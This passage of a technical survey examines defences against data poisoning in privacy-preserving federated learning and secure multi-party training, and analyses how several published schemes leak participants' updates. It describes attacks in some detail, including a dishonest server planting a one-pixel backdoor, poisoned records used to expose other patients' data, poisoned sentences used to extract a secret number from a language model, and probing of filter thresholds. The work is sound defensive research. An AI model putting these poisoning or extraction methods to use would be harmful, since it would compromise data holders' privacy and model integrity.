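FLTrust needs about 16 times as much traffic as plain averaging in every row, but the number of servers makes a far bigger difference. When the protocol must protect against a server that breaks the rules, adding a third server cuts FLTrust's traffic by a factor of about 300. The third server requires fairly little extra trust, since two servers must still collude to read the updates, although there are now three pairs that could do so instead of one. If a group of hospitals can find a third independent organisation to run a server, it should probably do so.

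FLAME is harder to run this way because it compares the direction of every model with that of every other. In a bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov (2025) built two versions. In the full version, the servers compute everything on shares, while in the leaky version they reveal some intermediate statistics to save time. Comparing all the pairs took most of the time, and Yordanov concluded that the time saved by the leaky version did not justify the loss of privacy.

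Even the full version differs slightly from the original FLAME. Yordanov used a simpler clustering algorithm and generated the noise by adding random numbers, since true bell-curve noise is awkward to produce on shares. The sum of twelve uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, minus 6, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But it always lies between -6 and 6, whereas the usual differential privacy proof assumes a bell curve without limits.

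Chandran and colleagues instead chose a distance measure that takes little computation on shares. Each data holder sends one server a short random seed and the other its update, masked with numbers generated from the seed, so it sends hardly more data than in unprotected federated learning. The servers then compare every pair of updates by Hamming distance, the number of binary digits in which they differ. They add up each data holder's distances to all the others and reject anyone whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. For 100 data holders and 100,000 parameters, the servers exchange 7 GB per round, 6.8 GB of it for the filter. ScionFL, a related system with three servers, needs about an eighth as much.

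The filter did badly against wrong labels, the tested attack closest to the problem of data sanitisation. When 20% of the data holders were malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits was 68.8% with the filter, 77.2% with plain averaging and 84.4% with FLTrust.

Part of the reason may be the threshold. In any set of numbers, the share that lies more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean is less than

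$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

which is 20% for $k = 2$. If 20% of the data holders are malicious and all have unusually large distances, the filter therefore can't reject all of them, however far away their updates are. They inflate the standard deviation too much, as the ten poisons at 6 did in the data filter. Secure computation faithfully reproduces such mistakes, because it gives the same result as the rule would on readable updates.

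### Masks shared by several updates

Several published schemes try to save computation by masking the updates, decrypting the masked values and comparing those. If the updates share a mask, an attacker who knows one update can work out the others. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found this flaw in ShieldFL, a two-server system that adds the same noise to every update. Suppose three updates are 3, 5 and 4, and the noise is 7, so the masked values are 10, 12 and 11. An attacker who has compromised the first data holder knows that its update was 3, subtracts this from 10 to get the noise, and can then subtract the noise from the other two values to recover their updates.

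LSFL has a similar weakness. Each data holder sends $w_i + \epsilon_i$ to one server and $w_i - \epsilon_i$ to the other, with its own random noise $\epsilon_i$. The second server halves each number it received, subtracts the average model $\bar w$, and sends the results to the first server so that it can look for outliers:

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_i - \epsilon_i) - \bar w$$

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single data holder can help the first server undo this. Suppose holder A has the update 3 and noise 10, and holder B has the update 5 and noise −4. The first server receives 13 and 1, and the second receives −7 and 9. The average update is 4, so the differences are −7.5 and 0.5. If A tells the first server that it sent −7 to the second, the first server can calculate that B sent the second server 2 × (0.5 + 7.5) − 7 = 9. Averaging this with the 1 it received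 from B gives B's update, 5. The same calculation exposes every other participant's update. PEFL, another two-server scheme, also leaked the updates, and Gehlhar and colleagues describe it as completely broken.

Kasyap and colleagues designed PRoVeFL to avoid such failures and to support many robust rules. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows servers to compute on encrypted numbers. Only all the servers together can decrypt, so a single honest server can prevent the others from reading the updates. The servers jointly choose a secret random multiplier $r$, the same for everyone, and each data holder multiplies its encrypted update by it. To sort two values, the servers decrypt only

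$$r\,(u_i - u_j)$$

The servers learn from the sign which update is larger, and they can do the rest of the sorting with readable numbers. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, the amount of traffic depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | 50 data holders | 100 data holders | 200 data holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust | 0.13 GB | 0.26 GB | 0.53 GB |
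| Trimmed mean | 0.82 GB | 2.26 GB | 5.92 GB |
| Krum | 3.22 GB | 13.03 GB | 26.18 GB |

PRoVeFL is fast, but its claim to privacy is doubtful. Kasyap and colleagues argue that the random multiplier $r$ makes each decrypted number look random, but all of the numbers share the same $r$, so it doesn't hide their ratios. If the updates are 3, 5 and 4 and $r$ is 7, the servers see 14 and 7 as the differences of the second and third updates from the first, and learn that one difference is twice the other. If the first two data holders collude with a server, they know that their own updates differ by 2, so they can work out that $r$ is 7 and the third update is 4.

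To keep colluders from recovering $r$, the paper adds a small random number to each masked value. This number must be small enough to preserve the order of the updates, so it is too small to hide them. Suppose $r$ is 7,000,000 and the servers see 14,000,512 and 7,000,130. The colluders divide the first by 2, take 7,000,256 as their estimate of $r$, and get 0.99998 for the second gap. This gives them the third update to four decimal places, even though they don't know $r$ exactly.

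A more serious problem is that its commitments can reveal the updates. Each data holder publishes $g^u$ for every number $u$ in its update, where $g$ is public, so that others can check the servers' work. Unlike the commitments above, these contain no random part. Because $g^0 = 1$, everyone can see which entries are zero, which in a keyboard model can reveal which words a person typed. An attacker can also find the other entries by computing $g^u$ for every possible value and looking for matches. A number with 24 binary digits has only about 17 million possible values. Kasyap and colleagues rely on the difficulty of finding $u$ from $g^u$, but this is difficult only when $u$ can take an enormous number of values. Adding a secret random part would fix this, though the servers' checks would also have to change.

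Those checks may also take more computation than the paper suggests. It says that the work does not depend on the number of data holders, but its procedure for Krum checks every entry for every pair of data holders. With 100 data holders and 100,000 parameters split between two servers, each server would run about 250 million checks per round.

### Sums over small groups

A server can look at sums over small groups of updates, which reveal less than single updates but more than the grand total. Larger groups protect their members better but make attackers harder to detect. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 2, and a malicious update differs from their average by 10, or five standard deviations. In a group of four, the attacker shifts the group's average by 2.5, while the averages of honest groups have a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1, so the attacker's group stands out by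 only 2.5 standard deviations. In a group of 25, the shift and the standard deviation are both 0.4, so the attacker is practically undetectable. In general, a group of $g$ members divides the number of standard deviations by which an attacker stands out by √$g$.

Rejecting a group also rejects its honest members. To find the attacker, the server can put each data holder into several overlapping groups and look for one whose groups are all unusual. Herath and colleagues do this in DSFL, their replacement for LSFL. In their example with ten data holders, two servers compute the average update from all ten and from each of six random groups of three. They score each data holder by adding up the distances between its groups' averages and the overall average, then keep the eight whose scores are closest to the median.

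DSFL needs very little computation, and it worked well in simulations with up to 30% malicious participants. But those attackers used wrong labels and reversed the direction of their updates, a crude attack that remains visible in groups of three. The scoring is also flawed because a data holder's score depends partly on how many groups it is in. In the example, one data holder is in three small groups and another is in only one, so the first one's score is a sum of more distances.

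Overlapping groups also leak information. Seven sums aren't enough to work out all ten updates, as Herath and colleagues argue, but they may be enough to work out some of them. In their example, one group contains participants 1, 6 and 8, and another contains 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves the difference between the updates of 8 and 9. If participant 9 colludes with the server that sees these sums, the server learns participant 8's update. One colluding participant was also enough to break LSFL. DSFL still assumes that its servers don't collude, although the DSFL paper's abstract states that it no longer depends on this assumption.

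### What a rejection reveals

A filter's result can expose an update even when the filter itself does not. Suppose a server learns that three updates add up to 12, and that after one is rejected the remaining two add up to 8. The server can then work out that the rejected update was 4. DSFL has this problem, since the server sees the total of all ten updates and later the total of the eight it keeps. The difference is the sum of the two rejected updates, and if the owner of one colludes with the server, the server can compute the other update.

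A rejection shows that someone's data are unusual, even if no numbers are revealed. If hospitals in a group learn that one member's updates are repeatedly rejected, they may suspect an attack, bad records or an unusual patient population, any of which that hospital may want to keep private.

Attackers can use rejections to improve their attacks. Suppose an attacker wants to find the strongest update the server will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tries 0.5, then 0.75 if the server accepts that or 0.25 if it doesn't, and so on. If the threshold stays the same, the attacker can locate it to within about a thousandth in ten attempts.

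To avoid these leaks, Chandran and colleagues' filter gives each server only shares of the decisions and of the number of accepted updates. The servers multiply each hidden update by a hidden 1 if it was accepted or 0 if it was rejected, then add up the results without learning whose updates were rejected.

Lesaignoux and colleagues, whose proofs also hide the decisions, accept an update $w_i$ if the cosine of its angle to the sum of all updates, $\bar w$, is at least a threshold $T$. The usual formula for a cosine contains a division and square roots, which are awkward in a proof. Squaring both sides removes them:

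$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert\bar w\rVert^2\, \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0$$

Without the second condition, squaring would let through updates that point in the opposite direction. The proof now needs only multiplications and two comparisons per data holder, whereas a median needs a sort for every parameter.

In tests by Lesaignoux and colleagues with 20 or 30 data holders, their filter reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points across three datasets and several attacks, compared with 1.8 for an earlier filter of theirs that is impractical to prove, 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The filter did worst against an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the honest ones. With 40% of the data holders malicious, it classified about 81% of all participants correctly. The proofs took minutes and filled hundreds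 of megabytes, which would be manageable for a few hospitals. But the server still reads every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left that problem aside because they considered robustness, secrecy from the server and public proof together too much for one paper.

### Noise that hides attackers

Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but its noise can make attackers harder to detect. If the data holders don't trust a server to add the noise, each has to add enough to its own update to protect itself. When everyone is honest, most of this noise averages out. With 1,000 data holders and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average is off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03.

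Attackers can hide in the noise. Suppose that all honest data holders have the same true value for a parameter, and that their noisy reports form a bell curve around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two bell curves whose centres are a small distance $\delta$ apart overlap almost entirely. If attackers make up a share $\alpha$ of the participants, they can fill in the parts that don't overlap, so that the server sees the same distribution of reports whichever centre is correct. This is possible up to a distance of about

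$$\delta \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The server has to give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least $\delta/2$ in one of them. With 10% attackers and a standard deviation of 1, this minimum is about 0.14, more than four times the error from the noise alone (about 0.03). Adding honest data holders reduces the error from the noise, but it doesn't lower the minimum as long as the share of attackers stays the same. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which raises the minimum in proportion.

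*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah et al., 2023) proves a much more general result. It applies to any method that tolerates a share of malicious participants and protects each honest participant's data from everyone else, including the server. The error of such a method has a lower limit, which includes error from combining privacy and robustness on top of the error each causes alone. The paper also gives an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit, so no other such method could do much better.

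Several servers can keep the noise from interfering with the filter by adding it after the filter has run. Chandran and colleagues have two servers each add their own noise to the hidden total, so a server that subtracts its own noise still can't remove the other's. This depends on the two servers not colluding. Their formal guarantee is also questionable, because they set the amount of noise according to how much the private updates differ in that round. Differential privacy normally requires a limit that holds for any possible data, and an attacker who stays just inside the filter can influence the measured spread.

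## Running the filter on secret-shared data

Secure multi-party computation can in principle evaluate any function of private inputs, including a filter. Servers that hold shares of every example could therefore score and remove examples that none of them can read. Chaudhari and colleagues accept that engineers could build existing poisoning defences into secure training, but they prefer a design in which data owners train separate models that vote.

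Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) write in *UTrace* that conventional sanitisation methods cannot be directly applied to training on secret-shared data because of its privacy constraints. Those constraints prevent people from reading the examples, but a program can still process them as shares. It can also score and drop individual examples, which no rule for judging model updates can do. It is still difficult to run the filter efficiently and to know whether it has removed the right examples.

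### Removing an example without knowing which

A filter that measures the distance to the centre of a class needs fairly little change to run on secret-shared data, especially if the labels are public. The data holders first scale every feature and round it to a whole number. The servers add up their shares of all the examples in a class and divide by the number of examples, which gives them shares of the centre. For each example, they subtract the centre, square the differences and add the squares. They can skip the square root by comparing this squared distance with the squared threshold. The comparison gives each example $i$ a hidden bit $k_i$, which is 1 if the example passes and 0 if it fails.

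An ordinary program would now delete the failed examples. The servers can't do this, because the rows they skipped would show which examples had failed. They keep every row and multiply its gradient by the hidden bit, as Chandran and colleagues' servers do with whole updates:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\nabla\ell(w;x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i k_i}$$

If three examples have gradients of 2, 3 and 40, and the third fails the filter, the sum is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Two examples passed, so the average is 2.5. The servers still compute the third example's gradient, so removing the example saves no time.

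*Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, by Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues, uses hidden bits for training itself. Its classifier, a support vector machine, learns only from examples it gets wrong or nearly wrong. The servers multiply every example's contribution by a hidden bit, which they compute to be 1 for those examples and 0 for the rest. An ordinary program would skip the examples the model already handles well.

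Filters that work in several rounds lose more efficiency on shares. One method for tracing poison repeatedly sorts the training examples into clusters and discards the harmless clusters. Rose and colleagues point out that on shares every round must process the whole dataset. If a filter started with 10,000 examples and discarded half of the remaining ones each round, ten rounds would process a total of about 20,000 examples on readable data and 100,000 on shares.

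The servers can avoid some of this work by first shuffling the rows into an order that none of them knows. They can then reveal the bits and delete the failed rows, learning only how many rows failed.

### Comparing 10,000 pictures

A nearest-neighbour filter takes much more computation than a filter based on distance to a centre, because it compares every example with every other. A set of 10,000 handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, has about 50 million pairs, so computing the squared distances between them takes about 39 billion multiplications (50 million × 784). Computing the squared distances to a single centre takes fewer than 8 million.

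If each of three servers sent one 8-byte number per multiplication, it would send about 314 GB, which takes 42 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second. But distances don't need a message for every multiplication. Let $a$ be the difference between two pictures at one pixel, split into three shares, with each server holding two of them. Then

$$a^2 = (a_1^2 + 2a_1a_2) + (a_2^2 + 2a_2a_3) + (a_3^2 + 2a_3a_1)$$

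and each server can compute one of the brackets alone. With $a = 7$ and the shares 2, 4 and 1, the brackets are 20, 24 and 5, which add up to 49. Each server adds up its brackets for all 784 pixels before it sends anything, so it sends one masked number per pair of pictures, or 0.4 GB in total. The 39 billion multiplications become perhaps a minute of ordinary arithmetic.

With a fixed threshold, the servers can also test each picture's fifth-nearest neighbour without sorting 10,000 lists of distances. That neighbour is closer than the threshold exactly when at least five other pictures are. The servers therefore compare each distance with the threshold once and count the hidden results for each picture, which takes about 50 million comparisons.

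If each comparison takes around 100 operations on single bits, the total is 5 billion. The title of a 2017 paper cited by Chaudhari and colleagues gives a speed of more than a billion such operations per second for protocols with an honest majority, even with protection against malicious servers. At that speed, the comparisons would take about five seconds. With only two servers, the traffic would be far greater. Kasyap and colleagues measured 13 GB of traffic for Krum with 100 data holders, which involved about 495 million products. At the same rate, 39 billion products would need about a terabyte.

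Three servers could therefore filter 10,000 pictures, probably in minutes. A million pictures would take 10,000 times as much work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. Three shortcuts reduce the work, but each affects what the filter can detect.

- **Random projection** replaces the 784 pixels with, say, 50 random weighted sums of them. The weights are public, so each server can compute the sums on its own shares without sending a message. The distances then have a typical error of about 10%, and the number of comparisons stays the same. Rose and colleagues use random projections of gradients to save storage.
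- **Pretrained features** are the outputs of a public neural network, which the data holders can compute themselves. They often separate unusual pictures better than pixels do. But if the servers train on the pictures and filter on the features, a data holder can submit features that don't belong to its pictures.
- **Sampling** compares each picture with a random selection of others. With 500 pictures in the selection, the servers need about a tenth of the comparisons. However, if 20 of the 10,000 pictures come from a rare group, there is a 36% chance that the selection contains none of them. The filter may then remove the whole group.

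A rule such as "remove the worst 5%" takes more computation than a fixed threshold because the servers have to sort the hidden scores, using a method whose steps don't depend on earlier results. One standard method takes about 760,000 comparisons for up to 16,384 scores, which is manageable. Loss and spectral filters take much more computation because the servers must train a model on shares before filtering and another one afterward.

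The software may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), a study of programs that implement the well-known SPDZ protocol, reports that open-source MPC implementations are at an early stage and that none is ready for production.

### Servers that tamper with the computation

Protocols with only semi-honest security need less computation and communication, but they let a dishonest server interfere with the filter. In many protocols with an honest majority of servers, a dishonest server can secretly add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication. Escudero and colleagues used this weakness to plant the backdoor that Chaudhari and colleagues cite, although all the training data were clean. At each training step, their attacker added the trigger, a single pixel, to the gradient.

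Their classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Without the attack, the pixel changed the result in the attacker's favour 1.9% of the time. With the attack, it did so 99.8% of the time, and ordinary accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.9%. A second test, on CIFAR-10, is weak evidence because the clean classifier reached only 50% accuracy. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) reports further attacks that corrupt such training with little loss of accuracy.

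A similar attack could defeat a filter on shares. If a data holder colludes with a server and expects the filter to reject a certain example, the server could add 1 to that example's hidden bit, changing it from 0 to 1. Checking the finished model's accuracy would probably not reveal this.

Escudero and colleagues suggest removing directions in which the data barely vary, such as a corner pixel that is always black, because an attacker can use these without harming accuracy. They consider finding such directions efficiently on shares a challenge. The spectral filter involves a similar computation, since it needs the direction of greatest variation. Malicious security would prevent the tampering, but in work they cite, running a finished model with it took about four times the resources, and they expect a larger difference for training.

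### Choosing settings without seeing the results

Even with a faster protocol, an engineer who runs the filter on secret-shared data can still change the threshold but can't see what the filter removed.

Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, describe the same problem for model developers, who can't monitor their usual measures or debug data they never see. Their experiments show how much a badly chosen setting can matter. They ranked datasets of handwritten digits with different amounts of label noise by how much each would improve a model. One way to do this is to fine-tune the model on each dataset and measure the result, but this requires choosing the size of the training steps first. The table shows how well the rankings agreed with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

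| Method | Shortest run | 4 times as long | 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, large steps | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Influence functions | 0.96 | – | – |

An engineer who can see the training loss would quickly notice that the small steps are too small. With secret-shared data, the engineer can't see the loss, and might train 16 times as long and still get a worse ranking than the shortest run with medium steps produces. Influence functions, which Xu and colleagues recommend, have no step size to choose.

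Some thresholds are easier than others to choose without seeing the data. Zero is a natural threshold for a score that predicts whether a dataset will improve a model, but a score that measures how unusual an example is has no natural threshold. The engineers could choose one using public data that resemble the private data, or agree in advance that the servers will reveal a few totals, such as the number of removals per class, but none of the removed examples.

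### What removals and scores reveal

Publishing which examples a filter removed helps others check it, but also reveals which records are unusual. Publishing scores reveals more. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) warns that scores can show whether someone's data were in the training set and whether they were rare or had an unusually large influence on the model.

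Differential privacy conflicts directly with a published list of removals. Let $p$ be the probability that the list names a certain record if it is poisoned, and $q$ the probability that it names the record if it is clean, with all other records unchanged. Differential privacy with strength $\varepsilon$ requires

$$1-q \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned records would also have to flag at least 73% of clean ones. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the minimum given by a related condition is only 0.6%, but the privacy protection is weak, because one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 150. Fu and colleagues explain that the conflict is general, because a score is meant to measure the effect of a single record and differential privacy limits that effect.

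Adding noise is difficult because the amount must be scaled to the most influential record possible. Fu and colleagues found that most valuation methods have no useful limit on this influence. An exception is a nearest-neighbour method that considers only a limited neighbourhood. But according to *Should We Combine Our Data?* (2026), existing private nearest-neighbour valuation assumes a trusted server and does not protect the test data.

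The servers could instead tell each data holder only which of its own records failed. A hospital could inspect those records, which would solve much of the blind-threshold problem. Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which a result may depend freely on the recipient's record but must protect everyone else's.

The nearest-neighbour filter above doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose it keeps a record only if at least five others are close to it, and a dishonest hospital wants to know whether a certain patient is in another hospital's data. The dishonest hospital submits five copies of the patient's record. Each copy has the other four as neighbours, so the copies pass only if someone else has submitted a very similar record.

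### Appraising a dataset before buying it

Xu and colleagues study the sale of data to a buyer who has a model. The buyer doesn't want to pay for bad data, and the seller doesn't want to show the data before the sale. Xu and colleagues use MPC to estimate how much the data would reduce the model's loss on the buyer's test examples.

Adding an example with gradient $\nabla L(x,y)$ to the training data moves the model's parameters roughly in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x,y)$. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. If $g$ is the average gradient on the test examples, the estimated fall in test loss is proportional to

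$$g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_a}\nabla L(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the dataset for sale. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which gives the change in loss rather than the fall.) The buyer can compute $g^{\top}H^{-1}$ once on readable data. Only the gradients of the seller's data and one final product have to be computed on shares, which takes about as long as a single pass of fine-tuning.

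Suppose a model has two parameters and the buyer's part is (0.5, −0.2). A dataset with the average gradient (2, 1) scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and should help. A dataset with the average gradient (−2, −1) scores −0.8 and should do harm. Both gradients have the same length, so length can't distinguish the two datasets. A dataset can produce a long gradient because it contains something new or because it is wrong. When Xu and colleagues ranked datasets with noisy labels by gradient length, the order came out reversed.

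The method assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Xu and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers on data with wrong labels, unbalanced classes and missing features, but not against attacks. It would probably miss most backdoors, because the buyer's test examples don't contain the trigger. It also gives one score to the whole dataset, so a few bad examples among many good ones hardly change the score.

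Both parties learn the score, which reveals something about the data. If that is unacceptable, the servers can reveal only whether the score exceeds a threshold, which the buyer must set beforehand. After the sale, the buyer receives readable data and can clean them in the usual way. Appraisal is therefore useful for data markets, but it doesn't help hospitals that may never hand over their records.

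### Shapley values for a group of hospitals

A group that trains a model together may want to know how much each member contributes. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average improvement that a member brings when it joins each possible group of the others:

$$SV_i = \sum_{S \subseteq I \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of all $n$ members and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on data from the members in $S$. Take two hospitals and a starting model with 50% accuracy. Hospital A's data raise it to 80%, hospital B's data lower it to 45%, and both together give 76%. B's contribution is −5 points if it joins first and −4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, −4.5. A's Shapley value is 30.5. A persistently negative value suggests that a member's data are bad.

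With $n$ members there are $2^n$ groups to test, which is 32 for five members and more than a million for 20. In *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023) avoid training a new model for each group by averaging the members' local models in different combinations after every round. But both the models and the test data are private, so the servers have to test every combination without seeing either.

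Their first system uses one server and encrypts both the models and the test data. The second encrypts only the models and splits the test data into shares between two servers, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is very slow. It can also skip test examples that two models both classify correctly, because the average of the two models usually classifies them correctly too. The researchers prove that this always holds for linear classifiers. The table gives total computing times for five members and ten rounds. The times for readable data and for skipping are calculated from the speed ratios in the paper.

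| Task | Readable data | One server | Two servers | Two servers with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, linear classifier | 2.6 min | 73 min | 18 min | 10 min |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 17 min | 76 h | 11 h | 3 h |
| Targets of microRNA, neural network | 2.4 h | 114 h | 21 h | 10 h |

Processing all ten rounds in parallel would cut the waiting time to about a tenth. This is feasible for five hospitals but not for phones. Zheng and colleagues suggest calculating the values after every round to identify members with negative contributions early.

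The values are less reliable as a defence. They depend on ordinary accuracy, so a hospital that plants a backdoor but otherwise supplies good data may get a high value. The members also supply the test data, so a dishonest one can add mislabelled test examples. Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. They acknowledge that no system can prevent all leaks of private information, because the Shapley values themselves reveal some information about the members' models and test data.

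### Filtering inside an enclave

An enclave avoids most of the overhead of MPC. The data holders encrypt their examples so that only an agreed program inside the enclave can decrypt them. Even the loss and spectral filters, which are so slow on shares, then run at close to normal speed. Google has deployed such a system, called confidential federated analytics, to find new words that many people type on its phone keyboard. This task is simpler than finding poisoned examples, but the deployment shows that enclaves can process data from many phones.

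An attestation is informative only if someone reads the program's source code, builds the program and checks that its fingerprint matches the one the hardware signed. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the filter works well. As with MPC, the engineers can't see the data, unless the data holders agree to a program that shows the engineers removed examples.

The machine's operator can't read the enclave's memory directly but may see which parts the program uses, and when. If the program skips removed rows, this pattern could reveal which rows were removed. Careful programmers therefore avoid branching on secret data, much as in MPC, but with far less overhead.

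Xu and colleagues see an advantage of MPC in that nobody has to trust secure hardware. Their case grew stronger in 2025, when several research groups broke the protection of widely used server processors by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. Some of them recovered keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. These attacks require physical access, so an enclave offers reasonable protection against outside hackers but less against the company that owns the building, which is often the party data holders worry about.

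### Poison that exposes other people's data

Filtering also matters for privacy, because poisoned data can make a model reveal other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who contributes some training examples once and can later only query the finished model. This is what a dishonest data holder can do in secure training without breaking the protocol.

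Their simplest attack is on a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its $k$ nearest training examples. With $k = 5$, an attacker who wants to know whether a certain ill patient is in the data adds four exact copies of the patient's record, two labelled "ill" and two labelled "well", and a slightly altered copy labelled "well". The attacker then needs only one query, on the patient's record. If the real record is in the data, the five nearest examples are that record and the four exact copies, and "ill" wins by three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest example, and "well" wins by three to two.

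An attacker can't get such certain answers from neural networks, but a few poisoned examples still have a large effect. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker recognised 7% of the training pictures without poison and 59% with eight poisoned examples. In another test, the attacker tried to extract a secret six-digit number from a language model. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to the training text reduced the typical number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230.

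Tramèr and colleagues also found that when two parties train a model together and the attacker supplies half of the data, the error rate of such attacks falls by a factor of eight across all of the other party's examples. They say their results cast doubt on the relevance of MPC's privacy guarantees when parties can choose their data freely. A hospital that joins because "nobody will see the data" may therefore be expecting more privacy than MPC promises.

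A filter might catch some of this poison. Identical records with contradictory labels are easy to recognise, for example, and Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to hide their poisoned examples. Training with differential privacy protects individual records even if the other data are poisoned, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

### Attackers who cannot see the other data

Secrecy can also make poisoning harder. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares an attacker who sees the clean training data before choosing the poison with one who knows only the distribution the data come from. It gives secure multi-party training as a natural example of the second, since each participant sees only its own data.

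They study LASSO, a method that selects the features that matter for a prediction, such as which of many measurements are related to the severity of a disease. It chooses the parameters

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \lVert Y - X\theta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

where the rows of $X$ are patients and $Y$ contains the severities. The second term pushes the parameters of unimportant features to exactly zero. The attacker may add a fixed number of rows of limited size, and wins if a different set of features ends up with non-zero parameters. Both attackers know the learning algorithm. The only difference is whether the attacker chooses the poison before or after seeing the clean data.

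Deng and colleagues prove that, for certain data distributions, even the best possible attacker who can't see the data is weaker than one who can. A likely reason is that, in any particular dataset, some irrelevant features come close to being selected by chance. An attacker who sees the data can put all of the poison into one of these features, while one who can't has to guess which features they are. In some of their experiments on real data, an attacker who knew 20% of the dataset did little better than one who knew none of it.

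Koh and colleagues' attacks got past five filters, but they assumed the attacker knew the clean training data. A dishonest hospital in a secure computation would have to plan its attack from its own records, so it might do less damage.

However, secrecy probably doesn't protect a simple filter's threshold. If a filter removes everything more than three standard deviations above the mean of 10,000 points from a bell curve, chance moves the threshold by only about 0.02 standard deviations from one dataset to another. An attacker who knows the distribution can place a few poisoned points at 2.9 standard deviations and be almost certain that they will pass. If hospitals retrain their model every month, an attacker can also use what one model reveals about the other hospitals' data to plan the poison for the next.

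## Testing a whole private dataset before it is used

Data holders can agree on tests that each whole dataset must pass before training starts, instead of judging every example. They might require every age to be plausible, or the patients' average age to be close to that of the general population. These tests need much less computation than comparing 10,000 hidden pictures with one another, and they can be set up to reveal only whether a dataset passed. However, a failed test on an average doesn't show which records caused the failure, so the group has to accept or reject the whole dataset, including its good examples.

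### Range checks

The simplest test requires each value to lie within fixed limits. In hospital records, for example, an age below 0 or above 120 is wrong. A data holder can prove that a hidden age is within these limits using the same kind of binary-digit proof that shows a hidden update is short.

Range checks catch many typing errors and mixed-up units, and they limit the influence of any one record. A single age of 5,000,000 would raise the average age of 10,000 patients by 500 years, but if the check rejects ages above 120, one record can add at most 120/10,000 = 0.012 years.

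Range checks miss every wrong value that falls within the allowed range, such as an age recorded as 12 instead of 21. If a preprocessing bug swaps black and white pixels, every pixel still lies between 0 and 255, but a test on the average brightness would probably catch the bug. If someone swaps the labels of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it, no value leaves its range and no column's average changes. Only a test that compares labels with symptoms could detect the swap.

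### Proving statistics about hidden data

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol for testing datasets before organisations train a model together under MPC. The design is based on the observation that most of the work in a test involves only one data holder's data. For example, a hospital can quickly compute its patients' average age from readable records, and the other hospitals need only a proof that it did so correctly. If they computed the average under MPC instead, every hospital would have to take part in every multiplication.

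Each data holder first splits its data into shares for the MPC and commits to the same data for the proofs. The data holders reveal which tests they want only after this step, so nobody can adjust their data to the tests. They then work in pairs, taking turns proving statistics and checking each other's proofs. If a test compares several datasets, a short MPC on the proven statistics decides the result. Training then uses the shares from the first step.

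A dishonest hospital might load good data for the proofs and poisoned data for the training. To prevent this, the hospital adds a random number $r$ to both sets of data, and the parties then jointly draw a random number $\beta$. They use the shares to compute

$$\rho = r + \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k\,\beta^k$$

and the hospital proves that its commitments give the same result. Suppose the data are 3 and 5, $r$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 2. The result is 10 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 36. If the hospital had loaded 3 and 6 for training, the shares would give 40 and the proof would fail. The random $r$ keeps $\rho$ from revealing anything about the data.

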